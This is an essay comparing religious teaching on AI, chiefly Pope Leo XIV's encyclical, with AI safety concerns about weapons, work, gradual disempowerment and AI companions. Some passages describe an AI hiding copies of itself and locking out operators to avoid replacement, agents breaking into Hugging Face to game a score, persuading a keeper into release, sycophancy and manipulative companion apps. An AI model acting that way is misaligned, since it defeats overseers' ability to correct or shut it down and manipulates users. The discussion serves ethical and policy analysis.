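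Some people who fear superintelligence regard autonomous weapons as a side issue. Drone software mostly recognises objects and steers towards them, and it does not plan beyond the battle. A superintelligent system might not need drones if it could persuade people to work for it. This argument seems right about the weapons themselves, but less so about the race to develop AI. Treaties on drones would not make a laboratory's most advanced system safer, but governments that have learned to trust each other's restraint over weapons may find it easier to slow down other AI development.

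### Two meanings of human control

"Human control" can mean that a person decides on each killing, or that humanity is able to correct or stop its AI systems at all. The two usually appear together in debates about weapons, so it helps to imagine cases in which one exists without the other.

Suppose a commander orders a perfectly obedient drone to kill every enemy soldier who enters a certain valley before dawn. It kills all of them, spares every shepherd, and stops when the commander calls it off. Humans have complete control over the AI, but nobody decided that the third man to enter the valley should die. A human sentry might have noticed that he was very young, or that he seemed to be deserting, and let him go.

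Francis would find this drone as unacceptable as an unreliable one. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives a similar reason: the person who authorises such a weapon is "never made to look the killing in the eye". The article calls this a moral line and expresses distrust of talk of "acceptable risk", the idea most safety researchers would start from.

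A good objection to Francis's rule is that a gunner who shells a hillside doesn't decide about individuals either, and may never see them. A defender of the rule can answer that the gunner at least knows what he is firing at when he fires, while the commander who launches an autonomous weapon may be asleep when it kills someone. This difference is real but one of degree, so the rule either prohibits some very old weapons too or needs a more exact account of what it means to decide on a death.

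Someone who worries about extinction would have little reason to fear this drone, and might prefer it to a less reliable weapon. They would have more reason to fear a million of them, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and a perfectly obedient weapon never would. The danger would then depend on who gave the orders. The dignity and extinction framings converge again here, because the missing safeguard is a soldier's conscience.

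Humans could lose control of an AI system while keeping control over killing. Suppose a system with no weapons manages a country's electricity. Its operators want to replace it with a newer version, but it has hidden copies of itself on other computers and locked the operators out. The power stays on, nobody has died, and human officers still approve every shot the army fires. A treaty banning all autonomous weapons would not apply, and Francis's sentence about machines and killing would remain true. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were a far milder case, but what they were doing also had no connection to war.

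A Catholic could still object to the electricity system because a whole country would depend on a system accountable to nobody, but the objection would have to rest on Church teaching other than its rule on weapons. Leo supplied part of such an objection on 30 October 2026, when he said that a reliable system is worth more than "one that is exceptionally powerful but whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). In the same remarks he asked for human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, so he used both meanings within a few sentences.

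Control over killing depends partly on control over AI. In *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, Balthasar (2026) argues that oversight has to cover a weapon's entire lifecycle as well as the moment of attack. If the designers can't predict what a targeting program will do, the officer who approves its suggestions is mostly guessing. But control over weapons doesn't ensure control over AI elsewhere, since an army could keep a thoughtful officer in charge of every weapon while a civilian laboratory lost control of its most advanced system.

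### Geneva and Shenzhen in November 2026

In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) backed a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. The best chance of meeting that date was the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026. Silverman reports that in August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged governments to "seize this moment". On 30 October Pope Leo called for "concrete steps" towards a ban.

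In a working paper dated 19 November, the day before the conference closed, the Holy See asked for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons while governments negotiate a treaty. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", and would regulate the rest. A ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles could probably remain legal. The ban on weapons likely to kill people by accident is a reliability rule that a safety researcher could also have proposed. The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation for AI, which INFOVATICANA describes as a body to supervise the development of such systems. If its powers extended beyond weapons, it could also help with control over AI.

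Governments did not agree to any of this. They decided that experts would keep drafting rules until 2028 and would recommend whether those rules should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The convention has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Midway through the week, campaigners had counted 98 states in favour of binding law (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a handful of governments can block what most of the others want.

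The majority could adopt a separate treaty without the other countries, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines after the convention had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still saved many people from mines. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be well worth having on grounds of dignity, because every person it protected would count. It would do much less to prevent extinction, since the countries most likely to race each other would be outside it.

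The Holy See also has a legal argument that needs no new treaty. Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines its position in light of the Martens clause, which has been part of the laws of war since 1899. Where no treaty covers a weapon, the clause still protects people under the principles of humanity and the "public conscience". Statements by religious leaders are reasonable evidence of that conscience, but governments disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal.

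Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries matter most to the AI race, met in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and China's account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). The "SI" in the headline is short for "super intelligence" but refers to AI in general, because Trump had told federal agencies in September to use that term for all AI.

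China's phrase is broad enough to cover control over AI, while Bessent's statement is about control over killing and other military decisions. His wording is weaker than Francis's or Leo's, because an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target would still count as "involved". No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement he described. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.

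## Work and the concentration of power

Many people in civilian jobs work at a machine's pace, as does an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds. Leo XIV (2026) warns in *Magnifica Humanitas* that companies bring in AI to raise productivity and then often make workers keep up with it, watch them constantly and leave them with duller tasks. He also worries about workers whom companies no longer want and about the power that a few companies gain. Some AI safety researchers have a related fear, that people could lose control of their societies by losing their jobs.

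### Why work matters beyond the wage

In 1891 many factory workers earned too little to live on and had no union to bargain for them. Leo XIII argued in *Rerum Novarum* that it is unjust for an employer to pay less than a thrifty worker needs, even if the worker agreed to the wage. He defended private property against the socialists but also supported workers' associations.

Much of that argument is about income and fair treatment, but John Paul II gave work a larger meaning. In his 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, he held that the dignity of work comes mainly from the person who does it rather than from what they produce. A street cleaner's work therefore has the same dignity as a surgeon's. A robot might clean the street better, but its work would not help anyone develop patience, make friends or find a place in the community.

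Leo XIV follows John Paul in chapter four of his own encyclical. He writes that through work people develop their abilities, support their families and build together what none could build alone. In some way, they also continue the work of the Creator. He calls work "a normal path toward maturity, development and personal fulfilment". The poor may need money in an emergency, he writes, but money cannot be the only response, because the goal is for people to live with dignity through their own work.

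On this view, a person with a good income and nothing to do still lacks something important. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed fewer library books, and many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. They were also very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of unemployment from those of poverty.

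### Jobs, profits and taxes

Leo repeats John Paul's judgement that unemployment is a grave evil. He welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks, but says that protecting jobs must remain the general rule and that higher profits cannot justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs". Because of the word "systematically", this probably rules out a company's plan to replace its staff wherever software is cheaper, but not a bakery's decision to buy a better oven and let one worker go.

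This rule is hard for one company to follow alone. If it keeps a thousand clerks while its rivals use software, it may go bankrupt, and then all the clerks lose their jobs. The rule therefore has to apply to whole industries, and Leo asks for shared rules, including international ones. He wants every introduction of AI to come with verifiable measures to protect employment, retraining and workers' participation, so that workers do not bear the whole burden of adapting.

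Leo wants tax systems that "ask for more from those with greater resources", and he lists "progressive redistribution" among the tools for the transition. He is uneasy that income from capital may replace income from labour. But he denies that governments can leave justice until after companies have produced the wealth, so a company that exploits its workers can't make up for it by paying its taxes. He does not say what to tax or how heavily.

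Leo discusses exploited workers in the AI industry itself in paragraphs 173 to 179, under the heading of new forms of slavery. "Nothing in the world of AI is immaterial or magical," he writes. People label the data that AI models learn from, and moderators look at disturbing material so that users don't have to. Many of these workers are young women on very low wages. Further down the supply chain, children crush rock for the minerals in computer chips. Leo asks pardon in the name of the Church for its delay in condemning slavery, and says that Christians must speak up now if they do not want to apologise again.

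His remedies are more transparent supply chains, checks by companies and investors for forced labour, and cooperation by digital platforms against traffickers. "Slavery" is a strong word for some of these cases. A trafficked child cannot leave, whereas an adult who labels photographs for low pay may have chosen the job over worse ones. Checks on pay and conditions would help her more than a boycott, which would leave her worse off.

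### Labour statements from other faiths

Anglican leaders reason much as Leo does. Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, opened a debate in Britain's House of Lords in June 2026 with a speech published as *House of Lords debate on the human impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She spoke of "dignified work where we can partner with God". She said that record numbers of 18- to 24-year-olds were already outside education, training and employment, and that she expected AI agents to make this worse. She asked the owners of AI companies to make choices "sacrificially", in the service of others. Leo also appeals to conscience, but he puts more weight on law and outside oversight, which owners cannot simply ignore.

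The Church of England's General Synod, its national assembly, had already passed a motion in February 2024 affirming the value of "purposeful work – whether paid or unpaid" (Church of England, 2024). The Diocese of Canterbury's *Reports from General Synod* records that the same motion endorsed the Rome Call. The word "unpaid" matters because it includes work done without an employer, such as looking after an elderly father all day.

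Other Christians put inequality first. In 2025, a consultation of 45 church leaders, theologians and academics in South Korea led to a call for a "spiritual revolution" against technology's role in deepening inequality, according to the World Council of Churches' *Faith leaders call for "spiritual revolution" to counter AI-driven global inequality* (2025).

Muslim scholars have raised several of Leo's concerns. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI can "displace livelihoods, and concentrate power", and that companies outsource traumatic moderation work to poorer countries. They cite a maxim of Islamic law that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. Applied strictly to jobs, the maxim would forbid most automation, because somebody nearly always loses. Jurists would therefore have to decide which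 losses count as harm. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy did not mention work in its resolution on AI.

Jewish law dealt extensively with employment before AI raised new questions about it. The Union for Reform Judaism's *Ethical Employment Practices*, which is not about AI, cites the command in Leviticus not to keep a labourer's wages until morning. That command would protect a data labeller whose employer pays late, but not someone whom nobody hires. Maimonides, the twelfth-century legal scholar, is more useful on unemployment. He ranked helping a person become self-supporting, for example by finding him work, as the highest form of charity. This is very close to Leo's view of financial assistance.

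### Power in a few companies

Catholics have usually invoked subsidiarity against an overreaching state. In paragraph 71 Leo applies it to technology companies, which he says are now the highest level of power in digital life. They hold the data, the expertise and the authority to decide, so they set the terms on which everyone else takes part. Suppose a search company changes its ranking formula and a small shop loses half its customers. Neither the owner nor the town council can find out why.

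In paragraph 95, Leo adds computing power to the list of what companies control and warns that power in few hands tends to escape public oversight. He argues in paragraph 108 that AI amplifies the power of those who already have money, expertise and data. In paragraph 109 he speaks of "the new monopolies of AI" and asks who can train AI models and who merely has to live with the results.

He bases his answer partly on the teaching that God intended the earth's goods for everyone, which he extends to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. Since many people contribute to data, he says, its ownership should not be "left solely in private hands", and societies should look for ways to manage it as a shared good. He also wants independent checks, fair access to data and a way for people to appeal.

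Leo XIII addressed unequal power too, between a factory owner and a worker who needed that week's wages to eat. Workers could narrow the gap by forming unions, because the owner needed them as a group even if he could replace any one of them. Leo XIV still supports unions but says that the old instruments "are no longer sufficient by themselves". A strike does little harm to a company that can run without its workers.

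### Retraining, redistribution and the case against wage labour

How much retraining can achieve depends on how many jobs disappear. In 2026, the World Movement of Christian Workers' *WMCW's Statement at the 114th International Labor Conference* approvingly quoted the conference's report, which said that AI was changing tasks more than "eliminating jobs on a large scale". If that continues, a bookkeeper who loses half her tasks can learn new ones. The American bishops were more worried, and warned in the USCCB's *Labor Day Statement 2025* that AI could "displace workers altogether". In *Labor Day Statement 2026*, Archbishop Shelton Fabre observed that hiring had slowed while the economy grew, though AI is only one possible cause.

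In Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that Leo prepared only for small-scale unemployment. Hashim thinks retraining suits that case but is "utterly unequipped" for job losses on the scale that AI companies hope for. He also complains that Leo gives no specifics on taxation and leaves out artificial general intelligence. Hashim is surely right about retraining. Retraining as a tax adviser helps a bookkeeper only if clients still want human advisers when she finishes, and AI systems may learn the job faster than she does.

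But retraining is only one of the measures Leo calls for. He also calls for redistribution and new rights to essential goods, and says that where work shrinks, societies must rethink its connection with citizenship so that people without jobs can still take part. He adds that no single solution will fit every country. Popes usually leave the details to others. Leo XIII named no minimum wage, but the American priest John Ryan built on his principle in a 1906 book, *A Living Wage*, and helped write Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913. That law came 22 years after Leo XIII's encyclical, and workers who lose their jobs to AI may not be able to wait that long.

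Hashim found the problem stated more clearly in Chris Olah's speech at the encyclical's launch. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, saw "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Supporting displaced workers would be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". He thought sharing the gains with the rest of the world would be even harder, because a handful of wealthy countries develop the technology and "we do not have a mechanism for this".

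If software from San Francisco replaces call-centre workers in Nairobi, most of the profit goes to California, where Kenya has little power to tax it. Olah never used the word "redistribution" and proposed no tax or fund. He was franker than Leo about the possible scale of the losses, but Leo named more of the tools for addressing them. Olah also said that commercial pressure can conflict with doing the right thing at every leading AI company, including his own, Anthropic. Any serious mechanism for sharing the profits would probably cost Anthropic money, so it would be unwise to wait for the companies to design one.

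In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, questions whether societies should still organise themselves around wage labour once technology could free people from it. He thinks Leo clearly believes they should, but finds the reasoning "oversimplified and superficial". He also says Leo does not properly weigh the harm of automation against the prosperity it has brought over two centuries.

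Some evidence supports Häggström. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. Part of the pain of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect. If hardly anyone had a job, that part might fade.

Leo would reply that income is not the main issue. He writes that a rich society that employs only a few people condemns many to "forced inactivity" and leaves them without responsibility or daily tasks. Most retired people have worked for decades, but an 18-year-old whom nobody will ever need has not. This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a monthly payment would be enough, but a weaker defence of wage labour, because most of Leo's reasons for valuing work do not require a wage. He praises Saint Benedict,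 whose monks worked without one. A Catholic could accept a society with few paid jobs if people still had useful things to do for one another.

### Losing control one job at a time

When people have a paid job, somebody with money and power depends on them, which may not be true when they volunteer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary people owe much of their influence to this dependence, and that AI could end it without any machine revolting.

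People lose income first. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and as consumers they account for about 70% of spending, so companies mostly make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complicated ones. If an AI can do those too, people have no other tasks to move to. Companies can copy it cheaply and run it all night, and any that insist on human staff lose business to competitors that use AI.

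Next, workers lose bargaining power. A union cannot win much by withholding labour that its employer can replace, and consumers with little money cannot threaten a boycott.

People then lose influence over institutions. Governments educate and listen to their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. If most revenue came from taxing AI profits, and AI systems did the work of officials and police, a government could ignore its people with few consequences. Elections might continue but have little effect on what the government does.

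Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying. Redistribution helps with income but may worsen the political problem, because citizens would rely on payments from a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but decide nothing important. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford to live, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction. Either outcome could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

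Each step is open to doubt. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies a fall in labour's share of income would raise wages, so a falling share does not prove that the process has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for twenty years, unions and parliaments would have time to adapt.

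The best objection is to the argument's last step. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The treatment of pensioners supports this objection. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. But pensioners have children who work and pay taxes, and no democracy has yet operated with almost everyone out of paid work.

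Oil states are mixed evidence. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi and Omani citizens, who are mostly fairly well off but have little say in government, so their situation is closer to the milder outcome than the worse one. Norway, which *Resolving the automation paradox* cites as a counterexample, saves its oil profits in a public fund and is still a democracy. It was already a democracy before it found oil, which supports the main advice in *Position* to pass the tax while governments still need their citizens.

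### Where labour and loss of control come apart

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the displacement of workers as one step towards a gradual loss of control, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from meeting people's social and economic needs. Leo, who already warns of changes to work "outside of democratic control", could agree with that without accepting any prediction about superintelligence.

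The connection has begun to matter in politics. In a 2026 letter, American unions and other groups asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, added its name after the letter was sent.

However, Leo and Kulveit disagree about who ends up with the power. Leo fears that a few companies will dominate everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues take that seriously, but also think the companies' directors could lose control, because a director who stops to check an AI's decisions will fall behind one who does not. Breaking up the monopolies would address Leo's fear but might make directors more likely to lose control, since more competitors would put more pressure on them to stop checking.

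Work also matters for different reasons in the two framings. Suppose a government guaranteed everyone a job tidying parks that robots could tidy better. Leo would see real good in these jobs because they would give people companions, responsibilities and a reason to get up. But they would do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, because nobody would need to give in if the workers went on strike. People would have more power if every citizen held shares in the AI companies that nobody could take away. They would then keep some influence without working at all, but Leo would still want them to have something to do.

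Protecting jobs would also not prevent a sudden loss of control. The attack by agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not depend on anyone being unemployed. The woman who labels data for very little money has hardly any power to lose, so a theory about people gradually losing power gives no particular reason to help her. Leo's reason is that her employer is mistreating her now, and that reason would be just as strong if AI never improved again.

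## Relationships with machines

AI companions are chatbots that companies design to engage users emotionally, often as a friend or lover. People mostly choose these companions for themselves, whereas employers who replace workers with software usually do so against the workers' wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, in which the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity.

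In paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV worries more that people will lose the desire for human relationships than that they will mistake a machine for a person. The two dangers need different remedies. A clear label or a patient daughter might correct a widower's belief that a chatbot loves him, but he would learn nothing from a label if he already knows he is talking to software and has stopped calling his friends because it is easier company.

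### The person as relational

*The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (Su, 2026) summarises the encyclical's view of human beings as embodied, relational, affective and endowed with a conscience. "Relational" means that people become who they are through other people. This is a claim about how people flourish and does not affect their worth. A prisoner in solitary confinement, for example, keeps all his ontological dignity but cannot live as the Church thinks a person should.

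Other people help us grow partly because they are inconvenient. A friend may arrive late, disagree with us about politics or need a lift to the hospital. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Church's annual day on communications, Leo XIV (2026) complained that chatbots are excessively "affectionate" and always available. He wrote that people who substitute them for other people surround themselves with "a world of mirrors" and miss the chance to meet someone different from themselves. This objection applies even if an AI system understands and feels, because a companion that only reflects its user is poor practice for living with other people.

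In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican welcomes AI that helps people form genuine connections with one another but objects to AI that replaces those connections. It warns that children who grow up with chatbots may come to treat people the way they treat a program, as a means of getting what they want.

### What other religious groups have asked for

Some strictly Orthodox Jews have voiced the fear closest to Leo's. In January 2026, senior Haredi rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, to plan a communal fast against AI. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that their main concern was social. One rabbi said that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear will not be able to handle friction with real people, which threatens *shalom bayit*, or peace in the home.

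The leaders of Gur, a Hasidic dynasty, went further the next month and forbade any interaction with AI systems, Israel National News reports in *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to a longer account from the same outlet, the ban covers "dialogue" even for work, but followers may still use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, under supervision. The rabbis objected to the conversation itself, complaining that many people had found "a new, available and convenient friend".

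Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone fears the mistake that Leo puts second. He told Jewish Insider that people who ascribe emotions and a soul to AI risk turning an instrument "into an idol" (*As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next*, 2026).

In *Is It Permissible to Develop an Emotional Attachment to an AI Character?*, the South African scholar Sedick answers a Muslim who asked about friendly or romantic attachment to an AI character. He writes that friendly use of AI is not forbidden in itself, but that Islam reserves romance for marriage and that emotional attachment to an AI may detach people from the human relationships they need. This is one scholar's advice on a teaching website, and it has less authority than a ruling by a council of jurists.

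American Protestants have mostly approached the subject through ministry and the law. Southern Baptist leaders issued a statement for pastors in June 2026, and its main drafter, Jason Thacker, spoke of the "unique dignity of all people and personal nature of ministry", according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). Letting a chatbot comfort the bereaved would presumably not meet that standard.

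In a letter to Congress, the Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025) opposed a plan to override state AI laws. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed the letter alongside Jewish and Latter-day Saint leaders. In *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie counts 43 signatories and lists "the boundaries of consent" among their concerns. The plan could have affected an October 2025 California law that requires companion chatbots to remind children to take breaks.

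### Loneliness and dependence

RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites research finding that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. Researchers can't easily tell whether AI companions make people lonelier, because lonely people have more reason to use them.

In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so something else in their lives may explain both the heavier use and the loneliness.

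*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the claim that companions are inherently addictive, although people who sign up for a study may differ from those who seek out companions themselves.

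The best long-term evidence comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them responded to a follow-up. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. At the follow-up, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average (heavier than about five users in six) spent 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation less time with people went with well-being about 0.14 of a standard deviation lower. Multiplying the two gives an effect of roughly 0.02 of a standard deviation, too small to notice in one person.

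The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The researchers accounted for people's well-being at the start, but they measured chatbot use, human company and well-being together at the end, so some users may have lost their friends before turning to the chatbot. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI altogether, so it is possible to leave.

These studies test Leo's fear only indirectly, because someone can see fewer people and still long for more company. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That person was dependent and unhappy but still wanted human company. The evidence justifies caution, especially with children, but it does not show that AI companions make people stop wanting one another.

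### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of coaching people to commit suicide "all while pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that it has protections for young users that many other products lack, including parental controls and break reminders.

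The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", so the same case covers both lonely teenagers and AI systems that break into computers.

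No court has ruled on these claims. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) explains that the states are suing under consumer protection laws. Such laws mainly punish deception and unfair dealing, so they would be of little use against an AI companion that didn't deceive users and did what its advertising promised.

The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, which would address the risk of users mistaking them for people. It would also ban AI companions for minors, which would address emotional attachment. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Leo went further in his January message, writing that regulation can protect "individuals",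 and not only children, from forming emotional attachments to chatbots.

### How safety researchers see the same chatbots

AI safety researchers call flattery by chatbots sycophancy and treat it as a failure of alignment. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Training can therefore reward flattery even when the developers wanted honesty. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar fault, since they pursued a passing score by means nobody wanted.

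In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The company then added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

Manipulation raises the question of whom a system should be aligned with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when people said goodbye, and that these tactics kept people chatting. If a company wanted longer conversations, its app was aligned with the company and worked against the user. A Catholic would say that the company was using a lonely person as a means to an end.

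The safety community also worries about persuasion because a system could use it to avoid being corrected. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the part of an AI confined to a computer. Using only typed messages, he twice persuaded someone who had been sure they would refuse to let him out. A system that could persuade an engineer in the same way could escape without weapons or stolen passwords.

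There is now better evidence than the two games that AI systems can persuade people. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Tailoring messages to the individual made little difference. This is some evidence against Leo's claim that chatbots' power of persuasion comes from "continuous optimization of personalized interaction", but a short exchange about politics is very different from a year of confiding in a chatbot.

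Affection could also protect a system from being shut down, even if it had no plan to escape. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to cause the protests or its restoration. But if people come to love a system that later turns out to be dangerous, its makers will find it harder to switch off.

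When the concern is extinction, it matters a great deal who is attached to an AI model. One attached engineer with the authority to stop the model could be more important than a thousand lonely teenagers. Leo sees the teenagers' loneliness as a problem in itself.

### A harmless companion

Suppose a forty-year-old man talks every evening to an AI companion with none of these faults. It reminds him that it is a program, disagrees when he is wrong and never tries to keep him talking. Its makers can correct it or switch it off, and he would accept a replacement. He does his job well and says he is happy. But he has come to prefer the companion to people, and over five years he has let all his friendships lapse and does not miss them.

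A safety researcher may find nothing wrong with a man spending his evenings with an AI system that does not deceive or manipulate him and remains under human control. Someone who worries about gradual disempowerment might object if half the country lived this way, since people who do not know their neighbours will struggle to organise a strike or a protest. That objection would not apply to one man's choice.

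People who resemble him may already exist. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues on a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use. A researcher who measured only loneliness would count them as a success.

Leo would find fault with the man's situation, but the Vatican's four senses of dignity do not easily explain why. The man keeps his ontological dignity, his living conditions are good, he experiences his life as worthwhile, and he has wronged nobody, except perhaps the friends he dropped. The objection has to rest on the relational view of the person, which implies that he is missing something good even if he does not feel its absence. An essay from Religion News Service draws on the Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins with the demand that another person's face makes on us.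 The man's companion will never need him to sit up all night with it, and the essay argues that with an AI lover there is "no one to be responsible for, and no one to be responsible to".

A critic could reply that the Church honours hermits and has never tried to stop anyone from building model railways. The hermit is easier to explain, because he gives up company for God and usually prays for other people. The railway enthusiast is a harder case, but the difference is probably that a model railway leaves him lonely if he has no friends, and loneliness may eventually drive him out of the house. The psychologist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger, as a signal that sends people to find what they need. An AI companion might stop people from feeling lonely without giving them what they need.

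This comparison holds only if people need company as well as relief from loneliness, which the man would deny. There is some evidence against him. In 2015 Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 70 studies and found that socially isolated people were 29% more likely to die during the study period, an effect about as large as that of feeling lonely. The studies were observational and mostly older than AI companions. If isolation shortens the lives even of people who do not feel lonely, the companion is harmful, and a safety researcher would have to object too. Otherwise, the Church's objection rests only on a view of the good life that an adult may reasonably reject, and the state should leave him alone. This does not apply to a child of ten, who has not yet learned what he would be giving up.

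The dignity framing also has to allow for people whose human relationships are bad. *AI Companions*, from the Institute for Human Ecology at the Catholic University of America, concedes that vanity, greed and manipulation can taint relationships between people. Someone with a cruel family may be better off with an AI companion, at least for a while.

The hardest case is probably a housebound woman of ninety who has outlived her friends and talks to an AI companion. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican warns that leaving the sick to interact with machines would deepen their loneliness, but taking her companion away would not bring her visitors. Pope Leo could let her keep it and still blame the relatives who stopped visiting once they heard she had something to talk to.

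## Why the Pope's 2026 encyclical leaves out superintelligence

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* gives AI companions a paragraph but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is roughly 42,000 words long, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026). Leo writes at length about war but does not discuss the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He mostly treats AI as something people build and use, for good or ill, and hardly ever as something that might act against them. He comes closest to the latter when he explains that "disarming" AI means preventing technology from "dominating humanity", but that passage is about competition between companies and between states.

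The omission is surprising because the Vatican had raised the subject sixteen months earlier. *Antiqua et Nova* reported that many researchers hope to build AGI, that some people expect it to reach "superintelligence", and that others fear these possibilities "could one day eclipse the human person".

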